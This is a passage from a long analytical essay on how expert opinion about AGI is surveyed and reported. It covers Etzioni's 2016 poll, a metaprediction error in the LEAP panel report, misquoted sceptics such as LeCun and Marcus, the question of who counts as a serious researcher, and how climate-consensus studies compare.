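Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article arguing that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That put the 54 people who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years in the same group as the 20 who thought it would never come, for a total of 92.5% of respondents.

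Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would group the same 54 people with the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years. More than two-thirds of the respondents can therefore be counted as doubters or believers, depending on which neighbouring answer a writer groups them with.

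The alternative headline, which Dafoe and Russell offered only to make a point, would also have been an exaggeration. Respondents had to choose one answer, so a fellow who saw a 60% chance of superintelligence in the next century would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" over "never", even though she didn't think it inevitable. It would have been accurate to report that three-quarters of respondents expected superintelligence at some point, most of them in more than 25 years.

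Dafoe and Russell also complained that Etzioni hadn't asked about danger. Someone can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be worried about it now. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was prominent in warning about the risk. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might be far off, and had written that the surveys in his book gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to dismissing climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

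They add that Bostrom did ask about danger. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered his survey with Vincent Müller gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This supports their claim that some leading researchers were worried, but it is weak evidence about leading researchers in general because only 29 of the 100 in that group replied.

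Etzioni's published response, in November 2016, didn't address the merged answers. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but said he and his critics still differed on many details.

The poll is better evidence about doubt than either headline suggests. Twenty of the 80 fellows who replied answered "never", so at least 10% of the 193 invited held that view, even if none of the others did. If the 80 had been a random sample of fellows, the 95% confidence interval for the "never" share would run from about 17% to 36%. But they doubted superintelligence, which is a much higher standard than AGI, so the poll can't show how many fellows doubted AGI. A fellow could expect machines to match people at every task and still think they will never be much smarter than the best human minds.

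Even careful summaries can contain small errors. AI Impacts begins its page by saying that Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows and found that 67% "of them" expected superintelligence in more than 25 years. That would be about 130 people, but only 54 gave that answer.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), which presented early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP), originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A reader would naturally conclude that experts saw nearly a one-in-four chance of something like AGI by 2030.

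But the institute had asked for a metaprediction. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress AI had made. The pseudonymous forum author titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
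- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked about the percentage. A footnote in its report described the answers as probabilities of what the panel would choose, but the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress itself.

These questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute scores forecasts by the square of their error, so her best answer is the average of the two percentages, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

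0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Her answer is 12 points higher than her own probability of rapid progress. It also matches neither result she thinks possible, 85% or 20%. If the institute had scored forecasts by the size of their error without squaring it, her best answer would have been 20%. As titotal argues, few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a long survey.

Readers also cannot tell from an answer of 23% how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is. Someone who shared this expert's view of the panel would give that answer if she thought rapid progress had about a 5% chance. Someone who thought it had a 40% chance would give the same answer if she expected half the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happened and 5% to see it if it didn't.

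titotal thinks that people who consider rapid progress unlikely will usually give a figure higher than their own probability. If so, the original wording made experts sound more optimistic about fast progress than they were. That would strengthen one of the report's main conclusions, since Murphy and colleagues emphasise that the panel expects much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

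Yarrow Bouchard, another forum writer, first noticed the problem. After discussions with both critics, the institute changed three passages in its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But an automatically generated summary under the institute's forum announcement still said experts gave a "23% chance" of rapid progress, and described that progress as "AGI-like".

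Even with the report corrected, the answers themselves may be unreliable. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the 23% figure averages answers from people who understood the question differently.

The institute asked about the panel because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score each forecaster's accuracy, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about other experts can get useful information even from someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens. He also argued that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's findings. titotal accepts that the report as a whole stands, but notes that only a few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general.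 He recommends asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is, and asking separately what the panel will say.

Bouchard also objected to the answer options. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. A panelist who expected much less would still have to treat "slow" as the best match. The average expert gave "slow" a 28% chance, and that figure could include the views of panelists who expect far less progress than the scenario describes.

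### What LeCun and Marcus doubt

Journalists who want a sceptic about AGI often quote Yann LeCun or Gary Marcus. The full headline of the Live Science article about AIMultiple ends "but not all scientists agree", and LeCun is the only dissenter it names. Because the article presents AGI as a matter of "when, not if", readers could easily assume that he doubts AGI will ever arrive.

Yann LeCun has said there is "no question" that machines will reach human level at some point. According to Live Science, he said in an October 2024 talk that current approaches are incompatible with human-level intelligence, which is a doubt about method. He also urged scientists to abandon the notion of AGI, but his reason was that human intelligence is too specialised to count as general.

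LeCun told AFP in February 2025 that the field won't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Without the quoted words, this would be a denial that AGI will ever arrive. Kristian Kersting, a fellow of AAAI, came closer to that view in the same article when he said that it would take computers "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. But a reader looking for a famous researcher who doubts AGI is more likely to remember LeCun.

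Marcus has criticised AGI in more ways, so he is easier to misreport. R&D World introduces its article on his October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society by listing three views of AGI: that it already exists, that companies are still building it, and that the idea is "a total misunderstanding" of intelligence. It then presents Marcus as rejecting "the entire framing". His quoted words contain several separate claims:

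- Society is betting about a trillion dollars on "the premise that AGI is close". This is a doubt about timing.
- "Scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, are observations that can stop holding. This is a doubt about method.
- The mind has different parts that work in different ways, so a system that only predicts sequences captures just one of them. This is also a doubt about method.
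- "Maybe we don't need AGI right now." This is a view about what people should build.

None of these claims implies that AGI is impossible. Two months earlier, Marcus had written that hybrid systems might offer "a genuine shot" at it. His remark about not needing AGI also includes the words "right now", which suggests he did not think it was impossible to build.

| Question | LeCun | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
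| Can people build human-level AI? | Yes | Apparently yes, since he gives hybrid designs a real chance |
| Will scaling up language models be enough? | No | No |
| Is it close? | It will "take a while" (2024) | No (2025) |
| Is AGI a good name or goal? | The name is misleading | Perhaps not the right goal for now |

LeCun's statements in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what he thinks of models released since. They show that he didn't think AGI was impossible when reporters were quoting him as a sceptic. People who believe in rapid progress can also misuse these statements, by quoting his "no question" and leaving out that he considered the industry's main method a dead end.

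People could easily make the same mistake about other researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for arguing that methods that exploit more computing power work best in the long run. R&D World reports that he "publicly reversed course on LLMs" and saluted Marcus for his long campaign. But in the message it quotes, Sutton praises Marcus for arguing for "the limitations of LLMs". Nothing in the message suggests that Sutton doubts AGI.

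### How to check a claim about what experts think

A reader can test most claims of this kind by finding the original survey or statement and asking five questions.

1. **Whom did the pollsters ask?** Look for the list from which they drew the names. "Experts" may mean authors of published papers, members of a society, conference participants or entrepreneurs.
2. **What exactly did they ask?** Copy out the question, including any definition or assumption. Check whether it concerns possibility, method, timing or what other people will say.
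3. **Which answers did they offer?** Look for "never" and for a way to express uncertainty. If the only possible answer was a year, the results can't show that everyone expects AGI.
4. **How many people replied?** Find the number who answered that particular question, as well as the number invited.
5. **What did someone merge?** Separate any combined answers, groups or surveys, and see whether a different grouping would support a different headline.

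For a quotation from one person, the second question matters most, along with the date and the words that the reporter left out.

ITU's account of the 2023 AI Impacts survey is fairly accurate but incomplete. ITU reports that nearly 3,000 machine learning researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. It doesn't mention that only about 15% of the authors invited replied, that respondents had to assume no major disruption to science, or that the survey gave a much later date, 2116, for the automation of every occupation. ITU adds that a 2025 review of expert forecasts found a similar result, but the review is independent support only if it excluded the 2023 survey.

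## Who counts as a serious researcher

People who say that no serious researcher doubts AGI rarely say which researchers they mean, which makes the claim easy to defend. If someone names a doubter, the speaker can answer that Roger Penrose is a physicist talking outside his field, that Iris van Rooij studies minds and doesn't build machines, or that Jobst Landgrebe has a company to promote. Any of these objections might be fair. But if the speaker's real reason for excluding these people is that they doubt AGI, the claim is true by definition and no survey could refute it.

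People defend the opposite claim in the same way, by dismissing Demis Hassabis as a salesman and Ben Goertzel as an enthusiast. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, after Antony Flew's story of a man who insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime. When he learns that one has, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

A speaker can avoid the fallacy by choosing a criterion before finding out who holds which view. One way to check a criterion is to see whether it could be applied to a stack of CVs with every mention of AGI blacked out. A rule such as "has published three papers at a leading machine learning conference" could be. It may be a bad rule, but it would make the claim testable. If the speaker needs to read the blacked-out passages to decide who is serious, they are sorting people by their opinions.

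### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for how scientists publicly separate science from other activities. Scientists describe science in whatever way best distinguishes it from their rivals, often to gain authority or money or to prevent outside interference. When the rivals also claim to be scientists, scientists use labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur" for them.

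One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. He competed with the Church for authority and with practical engineers for credit. When he contrasted science with religion, he said that science relied on observable facts and led to useful inventions. When he contrasted it with engineering, he emphasised theory and said that science was worth pursuing without any practical application. Tyndall chose the side of science that suited each argument, but Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science has both sides.

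A person can exclude anyone from the debate about AGI by switching between two defensible standards for who counts as a serious researcher. To exclude a philosopher, he can say that only people who train large models understand them. If an engineer at an AI company then disagrees with him, he can say that real science is independent and peer-reviewed.

Gieryn also describes a dispute in early 19th-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The philosopher William Hamilton would accept only the word of established anatomists, and he challenged the phrenologist George Combe to produce "a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on the theory. Combe replied that the experts couldn't judge phrenology fairly, because most of them had already expressed contempt for it.

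An exclusion can serve the interests of those who make it and still be justified. The anatomists had professional reasons to exclude Combe, whose theory threatened their authority, but they also had good objections. Hamilton's experiments contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, was larger in men than in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The objection to this vagueness was about his method, and it would have applied equally to an anatomist who worked that way.

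In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn studied many disputes over what counts as science and found no stable criteria that completely separate it from everything else. "Serious" therefore has no ready-made definition, though some criteria may still be better than others.

People on both sides of the AGI debate try to draw a line around who counts as serious. Gary Marcus made a disagreement about method into a test of character when he said that "nobody with intellectual integrity" should still believe in pure scaling. In *Are you feeling it?*, a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade writes that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory". There may be good arguments for either remark, but the labels themselves are not arguments. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, compares AI with physics, where a survey of about 1,600 physicists found continuing disagreement about dark matter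 and the meaning of the Big Bang. Few people would use a physicist's view of dark matter to decide whether she is a real physicist.

### How predicting AGI lost its respectability

In the 1960s, leading AI researchers openly predicted human-level machines. The best-known prediction is Herbert Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, traces it to a 1960 essay that Simon reprinted in a book in 1965.

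Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep many jobs. He thought they would retain their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in these jobs even if machines are better at them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and spending her time on surgery. Simon was bold about what machines would be able to do, though cautious about what employers would use them for. His prediction therefore falls short of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, but he was still predicting very general machines.

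Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967, he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he probably didn't say this. He vehemently denied it, and the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

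Other respected researchers were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told a panel in 1961 that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine. But he thought tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components shared each function. He also said that a friend had made a chart ranking computer scientists by how close they thought computers came to thinking, and had placed him "a little left of center", towards the believers.

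Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. He suggests sceptics may have been less motivated to write about it. If so, the famous predictions make the field look more confident than it was.

The predictions nevertheless damaged the field when they failed. In 1966, an American advisory committee reported that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Money for neural networks dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving limits on what simple networks could do. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that it had fallen far short of its promises. The British government then ended its support for AI research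 at all but two universities. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics, not AI. Donald Michie, who published his survey of computer scientists the same year, argued against him in a televised debate.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Money returned within a few years, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly because of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow problem. Muehlhauser concludes that this second boom was about useful commercial products and had little to do with human-level AI, so the field prospered again without making AGI a respectable subject. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers urged their colleagues not to overclaim, and McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations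 grew too high. The boom ended in another collapse a few years later.

In a collection of 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. He also knew of no expert survey on the subject between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. There is therefore evidence that researchers seldom made public predictions in those decades, but little evidence of what they privately believed.

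The ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, gives the field's own account of this period. After several AI winters, researchers learned to "avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did it instead. Many people who worked on machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and emphasised the statistical rigour of their research instead. AAAI itself did convene a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. But because AI researchers were mostly silent on the subject while philosophers wrote books about it, it was easy to say that no serious AI researcher believed in AGI.

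### What changed after 2022

People who now run AI companies remember AGI as an embarrassing subject. An article republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis stalling before he said "AGI" as he introduced the topic of a talk in San Francisco in August 2010. Sam Altman told Bloomberg that in 2014 people "were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recalls the goal as "cancelable".

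These recollections are plausible but anecdotal. Altman has a reason to exaggerate how isolated he was, because founders look more far-sighted if everyone else was wrong. Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2012 to 2013 poll suggests that researchers found AGI less outlandish in private. The median highly cited researcher who replied gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs by 2050. Most of the highly cited researchers didn't reply, but a good number of respectable researchers probably thought AGI was possible and preferred not to discuss it.

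Talking about AGI became normal soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to the AAAI chapter, advances in language models meant that some ideas about the future were "no longer futuristic". Its example is a written instruction telling an AI system to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. Most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. Many leading academics also signed public statements about future risks, despite the field's aversion to speculation.

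Some of this change was a response to evidence. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote on his blog that it had been far from obvious a decade earlier that known methods would work so well with faster computers and more data, and that intellectual honesty required people to update their views. But part of the change may be researchers admitting to views they already held. Where investors and colleagues expect AGI soon, it may now be embarrassing to doubt it, and some doubters may keep quiet as believers once did.

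### A thousand invented researchers

The share of serious researchers who doubt AGI can depend heavily on who counts as serious. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they doubt that anyone will ever be able to build AGI. The doubters are 1 of the 100 staff at leading AI laboratories (1%), 30 of the 600 academic AI researchers (5%), and 75 of the 300 cognitive scientists and philosophers (25%).

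| Who counts as serious | People | Doubters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 106 | 10.6% |
| Everyone except laboratory staff | 900 | 105 | 11.7% |
| Everyone except cognitive scientists and philosophers | 700 | 31 | 4.4% |
| Laboratory staff only | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Laboratory staff, without the one doubter | 99 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, everyone's opinion stays the same and every figure is reported accurately. One journalist could correctly write that more than a tenth of experts doubt AGI, and another that 99% of those who build the most advanced systems think it's possible, as long as each said whom they had counted. The criteria in the first four rows don't depend on people's opinions. In the last row, a speaker excludes the one remaining doubter for doubting, which makes it true that "no serious researcher" doubts AGI.

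The overall share also depends on how many people from each group the survey includes. If it had reached 100 cognitive scientists and philosophers instead of 300, the overall share would have fallen from 10.6% to 7%. There is no correct ratio of philosophers to engineers, so a separate figure for each group is more informative than a single figure for everybody.

The 1% figure for the laboratories could mean that people who work with advanced systems learn that AGI is possible, or that doubters don't apply. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, Altman said that OpenAI's pitch to recruits was simply to "come build AGI", and that it would "filter out 99% of the world". In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the remaining 1% included many smart people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 qualified people doubt AGI, and that a laboratory attracts 10% of the believers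 and 1% of the doubters. It would employ 90 believers and one doubter, so its staff would be almost unanimous before they had learned anything from the work.

Philosophy departments may also attract people who already hold a particular view. A student who thinks the mind is just a program might study computer science, while one who finds that idea absurd might write a philosophy thesis against it. The 25% in the example could therefore be as much a product of selection as the 1%.

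### Which qualifications matter

Publications are the easiest qualification to check, which is one reason the AI Impacts surveys use them. A paper at a leading conference shows that its author knows some area of AI, but the author may not have thought extensively about AGI, and few respondents in the 2023 survey said they had. A rule based on publications also misses staff at companies that have stopped publishing their best work.

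Counting citations narrows the group to people whose work has influenced others, but it favours older researchers and popular subfields. Someone may also have tens of thousands of citations for an image-recognition method but no special knowledge of what general intelligence requires.

People who work on the most advanced systems have information that others lack. When OpenAI announced its proposed proof about fluid flow in September 2026, for example, its staff already knew that a more capable internal model had produced it. This is a strong reason to listen to them about what current methods can do and how fast they are improving. But outsiders can't check much of what they know, and the laboratories recruit believers in AGI and often pay them partly in shares.

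Theoretical knowledge matters most in judging whether AGI is possible at all. Training a language model doesn't teach anyone whether a computation can reproduce everything a brain does, or whether a learning problem is intractable. Michael Guerzhoy found the gap in van Rooij's proof by analysing its mathematics, which didn't require access to an unreleased model. Outsiders can also be right about engineering. Muehlhauser expected little from Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique because Dreyfus was a philosopher in the continental tradition of thinkers such as Heidegger, but he judged it largely correct after reading it.

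The best criterion for who counts as a serious researcher depends on the question. Philosophers, physicists and complexity theorists know the most about whether AGI is possible in principle, while people who train large models know more about whether current methods will suffice. Forecasting a date also requires knowledge of economics and some skill at prediction. Surveying only engineers is therefore reasonable if the question is about scaling, but not if it is whether minds are computable.

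Many people rely on the experts they already respect. Aaronson wrote that many of the AI researchers "whose expertise I trust the most", though not all, had begun to think it might be time to worry. This is a sensible way for one person to form an opinion, and he was open about doing so. But readers can't treat such a group as representative of the field, because someone who trusts different researchers may truthfully report the opposite.

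### Money and reputation

The argument for discounting people with a financial stake in AGI is that the stake can shape what they believe, even if they aren't lying. A company that has to raise billions of dollars benefits if investors believe AGI is near, and its staff benefit if their shares rise. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

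A statement that AGI is near can be much weaker evidence when the speaker has a stake in the matter, though it still counts. Suppose the head of a company would announce that AGI is near with 90% probability if the company's internal results pointed that way, and with 60% probability if they didn't. A listener who began at even odds should respond to the announcement by putting the chance that the results point to AGI at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Suppose someone with no stake who had seen the same results would say the same thing with 90% probability in the first case and only 10% in the second. Her statement should raise the listener's estimate from even odds to 90%.

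One argument against discounting the opinions of people with a financial stake in AGI is that the stake may result from the belief. Someone who concludes that AGI is possible has a good reason to found a company to build it. Altman says that he pursued AGI when doing so could have damaged his career. Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as informative, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". People who risk their own savings on AGI at least show that they believe in it, but the argument is weaker for executives who are betting other people's money.

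Excluding everyone with a stake would also remove people on both sides. Mint divides prominent experts into those who think AGI is a couple of years away and those who think AI still has far to go. The first group includes Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic. But Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, in the second group, also lead AI companies, World Labs and Advanced Machine Intelligence. LeCun's company benefits if investors share his view that language models are a dead end. Even the AAAI report would lose contributors, because two of the three additional experts on its AGI chapter worked for Google and Microsoft.

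Warnings about AI, like promises about it, can serve a company's interests. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of human extinction both help sustain the idea of an all-powerful AI. A chapter in AAAI's report describes a similar suspicion, that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work seem important and to distract from present harms. But it adds that one can reasonably wonder whether companies benefit from people believing that their products will end humanity.

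Academics have interests too. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Someone who has argued for decades that a method will fail also risks their reputation if it succeeds. Such a reputational stake is harder to measure than a shareholding, and disclosure rules seldom cover it.

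Discounting the views of researchers with a stake in AGI is better than excluding them, because readers can then take account of statements that go against the speaker's interests. LeCun was still at Meta, which was spending heavily on its own language models, when he told AFP that scaling up such models would not produce human-level AI. Hassabis's admission that continuous learning and reliable reasoning remain unsolved is more informative coming from him than from a rival. A stake also doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. Readers can check a proof or a published experiment without trusting its author, so a stake matters most for claims that rest on the speaker's judgement or on secret results.

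### Whether experts make better forecasts

One reason not to count only experts' opinions is that their predictions of AI progress may be no better than other people's. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

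The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace pointed out that the public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there was an error. They had apparently misread a column about how people had arrived at their predictions. People who cite the paper to show that AI experts predict no better than the public are relying on a result that Armstrong and Sotala no longer defend.

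The predictions weren't a representative sample either. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a collection that grew out of the same search. About 70% came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for an organisation concerned with advanced AI had assembled the original list, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with other social networks would have found different forecasts.

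The failed predictions also don't show that AGI forecasters are always wrong. Simon's twenty years have passed, so we know he was mistaken, but a forecast of 2060 can't fail for decades. Until someone builds AGI, the forecasts that have come due will all be failures, even if some of those still pending are excellent. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field, because without them nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust.

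Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to check. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its panel's predictions about METR's measure of software tasks fit this. METR's result of 3.1 hours in May was already close to what the experts expected for December, and the Forecasting Research Institute also gives the other groups' median forecasts:

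| Group | Length of task by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The May result was already higher than the public's forecast for December. If the final figure is above 3.2 hours, the experts' forecast will have been closer than the public's. But the experts did no better than the superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general. All three groups made similar forecasts for 2026 but differed much more about when the measure would reach eight hours.

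One benchmark can't show how well anyone predicts AGI, and underestimating progress on it has no direct bearing on whether AGI is possible. People who deny that possibility are also hard to score, because building AGI would prove them wrong but no number of years without it would prove them right. Track records may eventually help show whose predicted dates to trust, but they don't yet justify excluding any of the three invented groups from a count of doubters.

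### Open letters and joint papers

People often use open letters to show what researchers think. The best known is the "pause" letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many well-known academics signed it. The signatures show how many people support a letter, but not how many others in the field disagree, have no opinion or never saw it.

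If 1,000 AI researchers signed a letter, they would be about 0.6% of the names on O'Donovan and colleagues' list of people who recently published AI-related papers. Not signing wouldn't make the other 99.4% opponents, and another 1,000 researchers could easily sign a rival letter. Neither letter would show which view is more common.

Whether someone signed the pause letter is also a poor guide to what they think about AGI. Marcus signed it, although he doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

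Joint papers have a similar problem because co-authors choose one another. If twenty co-authors agree that AGI may come soon, this shows only that twenty people were willing to sign that sentence, perhaps after softening it several times. The letters and joint papers of 2026 can't show the balance of opinion any better than earlier ones, however eminent their authors.

They can still refute a universal claim, because they give names and readers can check the signatories' qualifications.

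### How climate-consensus studies differ

People who claim a consensus on AGI sometimes compare it with the consensus that human activity is warming the climate. Researchers have measured the climate consensus by systematically reading the scientific literature, which avoids relying on whoever volunteers to sign a letter. In 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on global climate change published in scientific journals between 1993 and 2003. She judged that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus and that none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

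John Cook and colleagues did this on a larger scale in 2013. They classified 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 and found that 66.4% took no position on whether people were causing global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The well-known 97% is the share of endorsements among the third of abstracts that took a position. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and 1,200 did. By their ratings, only 35.5% of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the consensus.

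These studies avoid several of the problems with claims about AGI. The researchers chose search terms and categories in advance, and they looked for rejections as well as endorsements. No author whose paper matched the search could be left out because someone thought her unserious. The 97% also comes with a published figure for how many papers took no position.

The same method would be much less informative for AGI, because most AI papers are about a particular technique and would take no position. Suppose that of 10,000 abstracts, 9,900 didn't mention AGI, 80 assumed that it was possible and 20 argued that it wasn't. A journalist could report that 80% of papers with a position accept that AGI is possible, even though only 1% of papers took a position. The 80% would also depend on who had a reason to write, since people who take AGI's possibility for granted rarely publish arguments for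 it. On the other hand, researchers who want their work to sound important may mention AGI in passing, and a reader would have to decide whether that counts as an endorsement.

Climate papers also differ from AGI papers in that they report measurements and tests of a process already under way, so agreement among them partly reflects independent evidence pointing to the same cause. Most researchers think AGI doesn't exist yet, so a hundred papers that mention it as a future possibility may all repeat one assumption. Counting them would measure how common the assumption is, not how well anyone has tested it.

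The second stage of Cook's study, in which authors spoke for themselves, would transfer best. A researcher could draw a random sample of AI papers and ask each author whether they think AGI is possible in principle, whether people can build it, and whether current methods will be enough. That would reach people whose papers never mention AGI, but it would have the usual survey problem of low response rates. Only about 14% of the authors Cook and colleagues contacted replied.
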